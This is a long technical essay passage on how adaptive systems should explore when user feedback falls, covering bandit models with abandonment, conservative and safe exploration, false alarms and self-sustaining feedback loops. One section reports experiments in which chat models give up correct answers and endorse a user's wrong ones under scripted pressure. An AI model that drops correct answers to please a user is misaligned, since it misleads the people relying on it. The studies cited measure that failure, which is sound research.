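Neither of these models lets the user leave, but the one in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) does. A service shows one item at a time, and the user likes or dislikes it. The user may then end the visit, with a probability q(s, r) that depends on the previous item (s = 1 for liked, 0 for disliked) and the current one (r = 1 or 0), and is higher when the recent experience is worse. Users return for further visits, and the goal is to maximize likes per visit.

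A service that knew how much the user liked each item would always show the best one. For a service that has to learn this, Yang and colleagues propose a variant of UCB with two different scores. After a liked item, the score of option i is

mᵢ + √((ln t + 4 ln ln t) / 2nᵢ)

and after a disliked item it is

mᵢ − √((ln t + 4 ln ln t) / 2nᵢ)

The symbols mean the same as in the UCB formula. A rarely tried item gets a large bonus after a like and a large penalty after a dislike. For the film service at t = 300, film E scores 1.00 after a like and film A scores 0.83, so the service shows E, which it has tried only ten times. After a dislike, A scores 0.37 and E scores −0.60, so the service shows A, the film with the best record. This is more cautious than switching exploration off, because the rule then lowers the scores of items that have little evidence behind them.

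To see when this is right, let V(s) be the number of likes the service can expect in the rest of the visit if it always shows the best item, given that the last item was liked (s = 1) or disliked (s = 0). Let Q(s, i) be the same number if it shows item i once and then the best item from there on. Then V(s) − Q(s, i) is the cost of one wrong choice. The main theorem applies when a wrong choice costs at least as much after a dislike as after a like:

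V(0) − Q(0, i) ≥ V(1) − Q(1, i)

This is condition (11) in the paper. Suppose that two dislikes in a row always end the visit and that nothing else does. Users like the best item 90% of the time and another item 80% of the time. With the best item, the service can expect 99 more likes if the user has just liked something and 90 if not. Showing the other item adds 0.1 to the probability of a dislike, and what that costs depends on the user's state:

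- After a like, a dislike loses one like and lowers the future from 99 to 90. The cost is 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1.
- After a dislike, a second one loses one like and ends a visit worth another 99. The cost is 0.1 × (1 + 99) = 10.

The same experiment is ten times as expensive when the user is already dissatisfied, although it produces the same information.

Under condition (11), the regret of the two-score rule over N visits grows in the long run no faster than

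ln N × (sum over the worse items of [V(1) − Q(1, i)] / 2Δᵢ²)

where Δᵢ is the difference in average liking between item i and the best item. Only the cost after a like appears in the formula, because the total regret from wrong choices after dislikes stays below a constant however long the service runs. In the example the bound is 50 ln N. The corresponding bound for ordinary UCB, which explores equally in both states, is 500 ln N. A refined version of the two-score rule matches a lower bound, so no method that does reasonably well on all problems of this kind can beat it in the long run.

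Yang and colleagues simulated this example for 20,000 visits and found lower regret than with ordinary UCB. Regret rose when they increased exploration after dislikes and fell when they increased it after likes. Because the users were simulated, field experiments would be needed to measure how much exploration real users tolerate.

They also extend the rule to a user whose satisfaction s is a moving average between 0 and 1. The score becomes mᵢ + (2s − 1) × bonus, so exploration rises steadily with satisfaction. Feedback-triggered exploration does the reverse, although satisfaction here is the same kind of signal as the robot's short-term average of its reward.

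### When the opposite rule is right

Condition (11) can fail. The proofs of Yang and colleagues contain an exact test for it, which turns out to be the same for every item. Let a be how much an earlier dislike raises the probability of leaving when the user dislikes the current item too, and let b be how much it raises that probability when the user likes the current item. The condition holds exactly when

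a × V(0) ≥ b × V(1)

If a good item makes the user forget the bad one before it, b is small and the condition holds, so the service should be careful after a dislike. If a dislike makes the user likely to leave no matter what the service shows next, b is large and the condition can fail.

The table shows the loss from one wrong choice for four kinds of user, again with items liked 90% and 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues simulated the first two kinds. The other two rows come from applying their equations to further cases.

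| When the user leaves | Cost after a like | Cost after a dislike | Where to explore more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always after two dislikes in a row, otherwise never | 1.00 | 10.00 | After likes |
| 80% of the time after two dislikes, 20% after one like and one dislike, 10% after two likes | 0.26 | 0.57 | After likes |
| 10% of the time after any item | 0.10 | 0.10 | No difference |
| Half the time one item after a dislike, whether or not they like that item | 1.00 | 0.55 | After dislikes |

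Users in the last row have a delayed reaction. Half of them will leave after the next item however good it is, so the service has less to lose by using that item to experiment. For such cases Yang and colleagues reverse the signs, adding the bonus after a dislike and subtracting it after a like, and obtain the same kind of guarantee. Whether a service should explore more or less after a dislike therefore depends on five numbers: the four leaving probabilities and the average liking of the best item. A service that is already running can estimate all five from its records before it experiments.

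Kanoria, Lobel and Lu (2022), in *Managing Customer Churn via Service Mode Control*, find another reason to take risks with a dissatisfied customer, in a model without any learning. A firm can give a customer safe service, which always yields the same reward, or risky service, whose reward fluctuates. The customer's satisfaction is an average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. The customer stays while satisfaction is above a threshold and leaves at a constant rate while it is below. Safe service alone isn't good enough to keep satisfaction above the threshold.

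The best policy is usually for the firm to play safe when satisfaction is at or slightly above the threshold, take risks when it is slightly below, and otherwise use the service with the higher average reward. There is always a range just below the threshold where the firm should take risks, even if the risky service is much worse on average. In one example, the safe service gives a reward of 8, the risky one averages 9 with large swings, and the threshold is 10. The firm should play safe when satisfaction is between 10 and about 22 and take risks at all other levels. In many of the numerical cases, such a policy at least doubled the value of a customer compared with always choosing the service with the higher average.

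The reason resembles the delayed reaction in the table. When satisfaction is just below the threshold, a run of good luck stops the customer from leaving for a while, but a run of bad luck hardly matters, because the customer leaves at the same rate however far below the threshold satisfaction falls. Kanoria and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for other relationships between satisfaction and leaving.

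This is the closest the theory comes to supporting randomness for unhappy users. But the risky service is useful because it sometimes delights the customer. A film picked at random from a list with lower click rates lacks this advantage, because the best possible outcome is a click, which happens less often. The firm in the model also observes satisfaction exactly and knows the threshold. A system that slightly misjudged the threshold would take risks with customers who were still content.

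### When the user leaves for good

Yang and colleagues assume that users come back, whereas *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies users who leave for good. In its newsletter example, sending more emails brings in more revenue, but each reader unsubscribes permanently if the emails exceed their limit. The company knows how these limits vary across readers but not any particular reader's limit.

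Johari and Schmit prove that if the first sign of a reader's annoyance is that they leave, a company's best policy is to choose one number of emails and never change it. Suppose the company instead plans to send y emails this week and a larger number, z, next week. A reader whose limit is below y would leave under this plan, and would also leave if the company sent z at once. For everyone else, the company has already judged z to be the right number, so it might as well send z from the start. Increasing the number gradually gives the company no information it can still use, because it learns a reader's limit only by losing that reader.

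The best constant level x maximises r(x) × (1 − F(x)), where r(x) is the reward and F(x) is the share of readers whose limit is below x. If the reward equals x and limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best level is 0.5, which half of readers will not accept. If each reader's limit varies independently from one period to the next, the best level is still constant but lower. When a reward next period is worth 90% of the same reward now, the best level falls to about 0.24, because any reader may have a low limit in some period.

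The answer changes if users sometimes complain and stay when the platform exceeds their limit, because the platform then learns that it went too far. Under the best policy, the platform roughly halves the range of possible limits with each test, then settles on one level well before finding the exact limit. It would stop testing early even if no user ever left, because each further test risks losing a reward now for a small improvement later. In the paper's calculations, the platform should start above the best constant level when few users leave after a bad experience, and below it when most leave and the platform values the future highly.

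A complaint is useful in this model because it shows which way to adjust. When a user complains about too many emails, the platform sends fewer. A dislike of a film doesn't indicate a direction in the same way, but complaints about many other settings do, such as how often a voice assistant speaks or how vigorously a robot moves. If a system responded to these complaints by trying random values, it would ignore information it already had.

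Johari and Schmit suggest that future models could give each user a fixed stock of patience, which bad experiences use up. In a simple version, a user leaves for good after a certain total number of dislikes, and the best item is liked 90% of the time. Each remaining unit of patience is then worth 9 likes on average. Showing an item that the user likes 80% of the time loses 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1 like on average, whether the user has ten units of patience left or only one. The loss from exploring therefore stays the same as the user becomes unhappier, but the benefit shrinks, because ten units allow about 100 more showings in which to use what the service learns and one unit allows about ten. For this user's sake, the service should explore early and then stop.

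*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It considers a service that knows what each type of user likes but must work out which type it is serving. For a broad class of such problems, it proves that the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations.

If the information also helps other users, its value doesn't shrink in this way, and a service that considers only total regret might experiment most freely on people who are about to leave. Johari and Schmit describe a gentler way to learn across users, in which the platform gives each new user one constant level and compares the results. Under suitable assumptions, its regret over n users grows only slightly faster than the square root of n. Some users still get a poor level, but not because they are unhappy.

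### Exploring only from a budget

Other research compares the system with a baseline policy, a known and acceptable way of acting. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) require the total expected reward so far to always be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. Their example is a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

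The amount by which the system exceeds this minimum is its budget. If the baseline earns 0.8 per round and the permitted loss is 10%, the system needs an average of 0.72, so each baseline play adds 0.08 to the budget. Trying an option that may be worth nothing could use up 0.72, which takes nine baseline plays to build up. If earlier results show that the option is worth at least 0.5, a trial uses up at most 0.22, which three plays are enough to cover. Trying an option worth at least 0.72 uses up none of the budget. The figure of nine depends only on the permitted loss, and would be 19 at 5% and four at 20%.

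The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the option that ordinary UCB would choose. It then estimates what the budget would be after playing that option, using the lowest plausible value of everything it has tried. It plays the option if the estimate is not negative, and the baseline otherwise. Wu and colleagues compare this with a naive method that plays only the baseline until it has built up enough budget for all later exploration. In the example, the naive method multiplies the worst-case regret by about 12.5, ignoring constants. Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to the worst-case regret, and a lower bound shows that some such addition is unavoidable.

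Poor results from exploration reduce the budget, so the system explores less when things have been going badly, again the opposite of feedback-triggered exploration. However, the budget limits only total losses, so it doesn't protect individual users or moments. After 90 baseline plays, it could allow ten worthless actions in a row, and a user who leaves after two dislikes would be gone by the third. A budget therefore needs separate limits on single actions.

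The method can also be too cautious. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that could calculate its budget exactly. It had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the real algorithm had much more. Most of the loss therefore came from pessimistic estimates rather than the promise itself. They improve the estimates and let the system choose any option the budget allows, instead of only the UCB option or the baseline. They also consider checking the budget only at set times, which reduces regret further. This is reasonable for a business with monthly targets, but it allows more bad experiences in a row between checks.

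All of this assumes that the baseline is still good. In its basic form, Conservative UCB takes the baseline's value as known. If the user's wishes changed and the baseline's real value fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the algorithm would still count each baseline play as worth 0.8. It would reject an alternative worth 0.5, even though that would now be an improvement. If the designer measured the baseline again, the minimum would drop to 0.36, and the algorithm could try any option known to be worth at least that much without falling below the minimum. A fall in feedback can therefore justify more exploration even under a conservative rule, if the baseline itself has become worse.

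Returning to the baseline must also be able to repair the damage. In a bandit problem it always can, because one round doesn't affect the next. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can seem safe in one step but lead to a situation where even the baseline does badly. For example, an irritated user may no longer enjoy the kinds of films they used to like. The paper's algorithm evaluates whole policies to account for this, but the proof assumes that every situation can always be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a user who never returns.

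### A decision table

When feedback falls, a designer can combine these results by asking four questions. Has the world changed so that an action that used to work no longer does? Can the user leave, and does the next action affect whether they do? Is the baseline still good, based on recent results? Can the system undo an error?

It makes sense to answer the last question first, because none of the arguments for more exploration covers errors that the system can't undo. The first question is usually the hardest. If feedback falls for one option but not the rest, that option has probably lost its appeal. If feedback falls for every option at once, the user may be having a bad day or the measurement may be faulty, and a restart would then discard good estimates. Any exploration recommended in the table should be deliberate unless the system has no information about which option to try.

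| Has the world changed? | Can the user leave? | Is the baseline still good? | Can the system undo an error? | What to do when feedback falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Keep to the existing schedule |
| Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes | Use the baseline and find out more, for instance by asking the user |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Return to the baseline and explore only from the budget it earns |
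| Yes | No | No | Yes | Discard outdated estimates and explore more for a limited time |
| Yes | Yes, mainly after another bad experience | No | Yes | Switch to the best-tested alternative and explore after successes |
| Yes | Yes, almost whatever comes next | No | Yes | Explore now, starting with promising options that the system has rarely tried |
| Yes | Yes, for good and without warning | No | No, because the user is gone | Choose one careful setting for each user and learn by comparing users |
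| Yes, no or unclear | Yes or no | Yes or no | No, because the action does lasting harm | Do not experiment with that action |

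## Checking for false alarms and for a loop that feeds itself

A fall in feedback isn't enough to answer the first question in the decision table, whether the world has changed. The fall may be due to chance or to a cause that no choice of action can fix. Exploration also lowers satisfaction while it lasts, so a system that explores more whenever satisfaction falls can remain erratic long after the original problem has gone.

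### Why feedback falls

Of seven common causes, only a change in the user's wishes clearly calls for exploration.

| Cause | Typical signs | Does exploration help? |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaves worse | The fall follows an update or fault and affects many users | No. Undo the change or repair the fault |
| The user's wishes have changed | Some actions lose their appeal and don't regain it | Yes |
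| Boredom | An action does worse with repetition and recovers after a rest | Partly, but planned variety works better |
| A bad day | Ratings fall for everything and soon recover | No. Wait |
| A distraction | Attention drops suddenly, whatever the system is doing | No. Pause or ask |
| A broken sensor | Readings freeze, jump or disagree with other signals | No. Test the sensor |
| A different mix of users | The average falls, but individual users' feedback doesn't | Only for newcomers whose tastes are unknown |

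Designers can find it hard to recognise when they have caused a fall in user satisfaction themselves. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. It later reversed two of the changes and fixed the bug. More random replies would not have restored the deleted reasoning, and they would have made the pattern harder to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic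 Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar episode from August and September 2025.

Boredom calls for variety, which a system can provide without randomness. In the model of Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, each option has a satiation level s that rises with use and fades with rest:

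s ← γ(s + u)

reward = b − λs

Here u is 1 if the system has just used the option and 0 otherwise, γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round, b is the reward from a fresh option, and λ sets how much satiation reduces it. They prove that if all options have the same b, γ and λ, and there is no noise, the best policy is to use them in turn. For five films with b = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the click rate falls to 0.40 if the service always shows the same film. It averages 0.56 if the service chooses among the five at random and 0.59 if it rotates them.

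Some drops in user satisfaction have nothing to do with the system. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (2022) combines 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records. On rainy days, people wrote 6.5% more reviews, and their scores were 0.1 points lower. They were reviewing stays that had already ended, so the rain can't have changed the service. The effect on scores is small, but it equals 59% of the average difference between four-star and five-star hotels in the data. Rain also affects many people at once, so averaging over more users in the same city won't remove its effect.

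An average can also fall without anyone becoming less satisfied. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) reports that the average comment on Reddit became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014, while comments by people who had joined in 2008 became 16% longer. The overall average fell because newcomers wrote shorter comments and kept arriving in larger numbers. A trigger based on the overall average can also miss a real decline. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes a social feed where the time people spent on each item seemed to increase during a session, but decreased among sessions of the same length. A designer can avoid both errors by comparing each user with their own past.

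This comparison has to include the people who leave. On Reddit, users who left early had posted less from the start, so average activity rose as they left. Satisfaction could seem to recover in the same way if exploration drives the unhappiest users away, and a designer might mistakenly conclude that exploration helped.

The signal sometimes stays high even when users are frustrated. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. Nearly all had hesitated over recommended items, and many had carried on with something they turned out not to want. Most recommenders record both behaviors as clicks and treat them as success. When a large video platform began to treat such unwanted engagement differently from real interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%.

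### How often chance looks like unhappiness

Suppose a user responds positively to 80% of what a service does, and this never changes. The service explores more whenever fewer than 70% of the latest responses are positive. In a window of 20 responses, that means 13 or fewer positive ones, which happens by chance about 9% of the time. In a window of 100, it happens about 0.6% of the time. If the service had 1,000 such users, it would be exploring more with about 87 of them at any given moment using the short window, and with about six using the long one.

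These figures assume that responses are independent. Moods and weather make bad responses cluster, so false alarms are probably more common in practice.

The longer window takes longer to reveal a real drop. If the user's true rate falls to 60%, the window's average should fall below 70% once more than half of its responses are new. That takes about 10 responses with the short window and 50 with the long one, or a week and a half versus seven weeks for someone who rates one film a day. However, the short window is also worse at confirming a real drop. Even when all 20 responses are new, its average is still 70% or more a quarter of the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for a window of 100.

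A better detector than a simple window can improve this tradeoff, but there is a limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it for the case where false alarms are rare. The shortest achievable average delay is then roughly

ln(N) / D

where N is the average number of responses between false alarms and D measures how different responses look before and after the change. If the share of positive responses changes from a to b,

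D = b·ln(b/a) + (1 − b)·ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

The CUSUM method from the previous section approaches this limit if the designer knows both a and b. For a drop from 80% to 60%, D is about 0.105, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 22 responses to the delay. For a drop from 80% to 30%, D is about 0.58, and the same change adds only four responses. A designer can therefore demand strong evidence with little extra delay if only large drops matter, but has to choose between slow detection and frequent false alarms if small drops matter too.

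### When a user objects to a right answer

An explicit complaint seems more informative than a low average, but users can object to correct answers. Recent experiments with chat models show what happens when a system changes its answer under such pressure. This isn't strictly exploration, but it raises the same question of whether a complaint justifies abandoning the choice that looks best.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models with reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pushed a wrong answer three times. The models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting it meant combining many clues. Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't reliably answer the question themselves. On the hard puzzles,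 models gave way in 35.5% of conversations if they couldn't normally solve the puzzle and 3.5% if they could. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave way on any reasoning problem.

Other tests found more frequent reversals. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a GPT model gave up a correct answer under pressure in 17–19% of trials and a Llama model in 23–32%, with large differences between languages. *SPINE* (2026) covers longer conversations and counts a collapse only if the model first stated the correct position. Models resisted unethical requests better than false assumptions, possibly because safety training teaches them to refuse such requests but no comparable training teaches them to defend a fact.

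Resisting every objection would also be a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not their answers were right. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, had room for only a short reply, its accuracy barely changed. With room for about ten times as much text, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. In general, an objection improves accuracy only if accuracy beforehand is below

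c / (c + d)

where c is the share of wrong answers the model then corrects and d the share of right answers it abandons.

If a system responds to an objection by picking one of four options at random, it corrects a quarter of its wrong answers and abandons three quarters of its right ones. Under this rule, the break-even accuracy is 25%, so random choice helps only a system that was doing worse than guessing.

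In real use, the accuracy that matters is accuracy on the answers people object to. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Then 43% of the answers they object to are right. Replacing those answers with random choices would reduce this to 25%. Reconsidering them, with the rates Lee measured for longer replies, would raise it to about 62%.

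All these objections came from a script, so the experiments can't show how often real users object to right answers. Records of real conversations show that users' feedback is hard to interpret. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 108 chatbot conversations. In the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Some of the praise was misleading because users were encouraging a model that had agreed to do something harmful. A small language model from 2024 detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

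Newer models may do better at this, but even a clear complaint doesn't always reveal an error. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort negative feedback from real conversations. The model classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest included cases like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and the user has already said what to change.

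The content of a complaint is often very useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Feedback about the error raised the share of errors fixed from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small model, and from 86.3% to 95.6% for a larger one. A system that reduces such a complaint to a low score loses this benefit.

Poor responses can in turn make the feedback worse. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that when chatbots failed to act on corrections, users tended to withdraw rather than give more precise corrections. A random reply to a complaint could start the same cycle.

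### A loop that keeps itself going

A simple model shows how exploration can sustain the dissatisfaction that triggered it. It is an original illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. The best-known action pleases the user with probability p, and a random one with a lower probability q. The system explores at rate ε, so its average satisfaction is

s = (1 − ε)p + εq = p − ε(p − q)

It then measures s and sets the next exploration rate with a level trigger:

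ε = k × (target − s), but never below 0 or above a cap

Each extra unit of exploration lowers satisfaction by p − q. If satisfaction is below the target and ε is below its cap, the trigger then adds k(p − q) more units of exploration. This amount is the loop gain. If it is below 1, each round of extra exploration is smaller than the last, but if it is above 1, exploration can grow until it reaches the cap.

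Let p = 0.8, q = 0.3, the target 0.7, k = 4 and the cap 0.5. The loop gain is 4 × 0.5 = 2. While satisfaction is below the target and exploration below its cap, the next value is

0.8 − 2 × (0.7 − s) = 2s − 0.6

This leaves s unchanged at exactly 0.6. Any distance from 0.6 doubles with each pass, so a temporary shock can have two very different outcomes:

| Satisfaction after the shock | Next values with k = 4 | Next values with k = 1 |
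|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.64, 0.68, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.76, 0.80 |
| 0.59 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.745, 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 |

With k = 4, a shock that takes satisfaction below 0.6 leaves the system stuck at 0.55. Exploring half the time keeps satisfaction 0.15 below the target, and that shortfall keeps exploration at its cap. Satisfaction would be 0.8 if the system returned to the best-known action. With k = 1, the loop gain is 0.5 and the system recovers from any shock.

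When p is above the target, this trap requires a loop gain above 1, but a gain above 1 isn't always enough. In the example, the trap appears only when k exceeds about 3.3, which is a gain of 1.67. A user who rates everything harshly could easily put p below the target, and then the system never stops exploring, even at a low gain. If p is 0.65, q is 0.3 and k is 4, satisfaction ends up at 0.475.

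Computer engineers call this kind of trap a metastable failure. When a server slows down, the programs waiting for it may resend their requests, which adds to its load and can keep it slow after the original problem has passed. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) identified 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Repeated requests sustained more than half of them, and engineers often had to reduce the load to recover. The researchers who named these failures, quoted in Brooker (2021), treat the loop, not the trigger, as the root cause because many triggers can start the same loop.

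*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a model of work moving through a computer system, that such a failure requires a feedback cycle. In its example, a server that handles three requests per round receives a burst of ten. Programs then repeat three requests per round, as many as the server handles, so the queue never empties, even with no new requests. If programs don't repeat their requests, the queue's length still depends on its past length, but the queue always drains. A feedback cycle therefore doesn't always cause a trap, just as the film service recovers when k is low.

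### What noise and learning change

The calculation above assumes that the system knows its average satisfaction exactly. If it instead estimates satisfaction from each new block of 20 responses, chance can push it into and out of the trap. With k = 4, a contented user produces a block below 60% about 1% of the time, and the system then takes nearly five blocks on average to stop exploring. In the long run, it explores in about a fifth of all blocks and average satisfaction is 0.76, although the user's wishes never changed. With k = 1, average satisfaction is barely below 0.80. With blocks of 100 responses, the system would enter the trap by chance only about once in a million blocks, but leaving would take at least 100 responses, which is longer than the average stay with blocks of 20.

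The model's most important omission is learning. Real exploration can discover a better action, which raises p. In the example, finding an action that pleases the user more than 85% of the time would get the system out of the loop even with k = 4. After a temporary shock, however, the best-known action may still be the best available, in which case exploration cannot raise p.

The model also leaves out users who quit and annoyance that carries over from one action to the next. If a random action makes the user less receptive to the next good one, each unit of exploration lowers satisfaction by more than p − q, and the real loop gain is higher. With a change trigger, exploration would eventually stop once the reference point had adapted to 0.55, and satisfaction would return to 0.8.

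### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to lower k. A designer can estimate p and q from a small trial with random actions and keep k below 1/(p − q), which is 2 in the example. If satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, a k of 1 or less is safe for any p and q, as long as the target is below p. Lowering the cap also works: in the example, any cap below 0.4 removes the trap even with k = 4, because satisfaction can't stay low enough to hold exploration at the cap.

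A time limit on exploration works when p and q are unknown. The system explores for a fixed number of actions, then returns to the best-known action for long enough to measure satisfaction again. In the model, satisfaction immediately returns to 0.8 and exploration doesn't restart. If satisfaction stays low during the pause, exploration wasn't the only problem, and the designer should look for one of the causes in the first table.

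The most direct remedy is to leave exploratory actions out of the satisfaction measurement. The measured value is then p however much the system explores, so the loop gain is zero. The system must record which actions were exploratory, and at an exploration rate of 0.5 it needs twice as long to collect the same number of usable responses. Annoyance at an exploratory action can still carry over to the next response and distort the result. To check for this, the designer can compare responses to the best-known action just after an exploratory action with responses to it at other times. If the responses just after exploration are clearly worse, the loop is still partly closed, and the system should leave those out too.

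## Limiting what the system may try

A cap or a time limit on exploration controls how often a system departs from its best-known action, but not what it does instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that a bad exploratory action in a video game loses some points, while one in the real world can cause damage or leave the system in a situation it can't get out of. Common exploration rules such as ε-greedy do nothing to prevent these outcomes. Very little knowledge is often enough to choose a safer action. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

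Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards which actions to take, and bandit problems are its simplest case. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods for avoiding such harm into two groups. The first group changes the objective. In an example from the survey, one policy earns 311 on average but only 44 in the worst case, while another always earns 310. A system would pick the first policy if it maximised the average, but the second if it maximised the worst case. The second group of methods keeps the objective and changes how the system explores, for instance by giving it demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk.

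With ε-greedy, changing the objective isn't enough, because it changes which action looks best but the random choices still come from the full list of actions. García and Fernández call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". A trigger that raises ε when users are unhappy makes this blindness more harmful.

### Why a cap on ε is not enough

The expected harm from random choices is

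harm per action = ε × q × s

where q is the chance that a random action is harmful and s is the severity of the harm. Capping ε reduces the harm in proportion, whatever q and s are. But if some harms are rare and severe, a cap may leave most of the problem in place.

Take a voice assistant that plays music and also controls the house. Let one unwanted song count as 1 unit of harm. Suppose that a fifth of random actions annoy the user about that much, and that one in 10,000 unlocks the front door at night, which the designer rates at 50,000. Per 1,000 actions, the expected harm is:

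| Design | Annoyances | Unlocked doors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,600 |
| ε capped at 0.1 | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| ε = 0.5, no unlocking at random | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| ε capped at 0.1, no unlocking at random | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Taking a single action out of the random choice helps more than cutting exploration by four fifths. The assistant can still unlock the door when someone asks, but it can't do so as an experiment. The designer also no longer needs to know how severe the harm from an unlocked door would be. If that harm is 5 million units, the capped design is a hundred times worse in that column than the table shows, while the designs without random unlocking still have a zero there.

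Making a dangerous action rarer only delays it. If one random action in 10,000 unlocks a door, a household that makes 20 requests a day at ε = 0.1 gets 730 random actions a year and has about a 7% chance of an unlocked door in that time. Across 100,000 such households, a door is unlocked about 20 times a day. A small trial would probably miss the problem, because a run of 1,000 random actions has about a 90% chance of including no unlocked door. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random actions without an incident.

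Lowering ε over time doesn't help either if exploration never stops. With ε = 1/t, the expected number of random actions still grows without limit, so a system that runs forever will eventually try everything on its list. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that if an agent explores enough to guarantee that it ends up acting optimally in any environment, it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated in a world where its destruction is always possible.

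A trigger may also raise ε when severity, s, is highest. The social robot varies its gestures more when a person's attention drops, which is when that person is least likely to see an arm coming. Suppose ε is 0.02 and s is 1 for 90% of the time, and ε is 0.3 and s is 3 for the rest. The average of ε × s is then 0.108. A constant ε of 0.048 would give the same amount of exploration overall but an average of 0.058, so the trigger nearly doubles the harm just by changing when the exploration happens.

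With other kinds of randomness, the chance of extreme actions can rise very quickly. In the film example, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the worst-looking film five times as likely, but lowering β from 20 to 5 makes it about 200 times as likely. The same happens when a robot draws the strength of a movement from a bell curve. If a movement at least 40 units stronger than usual could hurt someone, a robot with σ = 10 makes one about three times in 100,000 movements, and a robot with σ = 20 about once in 44. Cutting the curve off before it reaches the dangerous strength removes this risk at any σ.

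### Growing a set of safe actions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that ruling out dangerous behaviour by hand works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. SafeOpt, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), instead starts by allowing only a few actions that the designer knows are safe, then allows others as evidence accumulates.

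The designer must also supply a threshold h, which is the lowest acceptable average reward, and a measure of the distance d between actions. The last requirement is a Lipschitz constant L, the most that average reward can change per unit of distance. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. For every action x, calculate a range that very probably contains its true average reward. Call the bottom of this range ℓ(x).
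2. Add an action x′ to the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, find the actions that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest range.

The ranges come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar actions have similar rewards.

Suppose a robot can move at strengths from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, and a person rates their comfort from 0 to 10. The comfort threshold is 5, comfort changes by at most 0.1 per unit of strength, and the designer knows that strength 30 is safe.

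| Strength tested | Estimated comfort | ℓ | Distance within which other strengths are safe | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 ± 0.5 | 7.0 | 20 | 10 to 50 |
| 50 | 6.4 ± 0.4 | 6.0 | 10 | 10 to 60 |
| 60 | 5.6 ± 0.3 | 5.3 | 3 | 10 to 60 |

If true comfort at 60 is 5.6, further tests there can never show that 70 is safe, so the robot won't try it. The person might love strength 100, but the robot can't find that out if the strengths in between are uncomfortable. SafeOpt looks only for the best action it can reach through safe ones.

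In return, it guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ the designer chooses, every action it ever tries has an average reward of at least h. Single ratings can still fall below h. The guarantee also depends on L. If comfort can actually change by 0.3 per unit, comfort at strength 50 could be as low as 1.5, and the robot would try it anyway. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants don't use L to calculate the safe set, which makes them easier to apply but makes safety depend on the statistical model alone.

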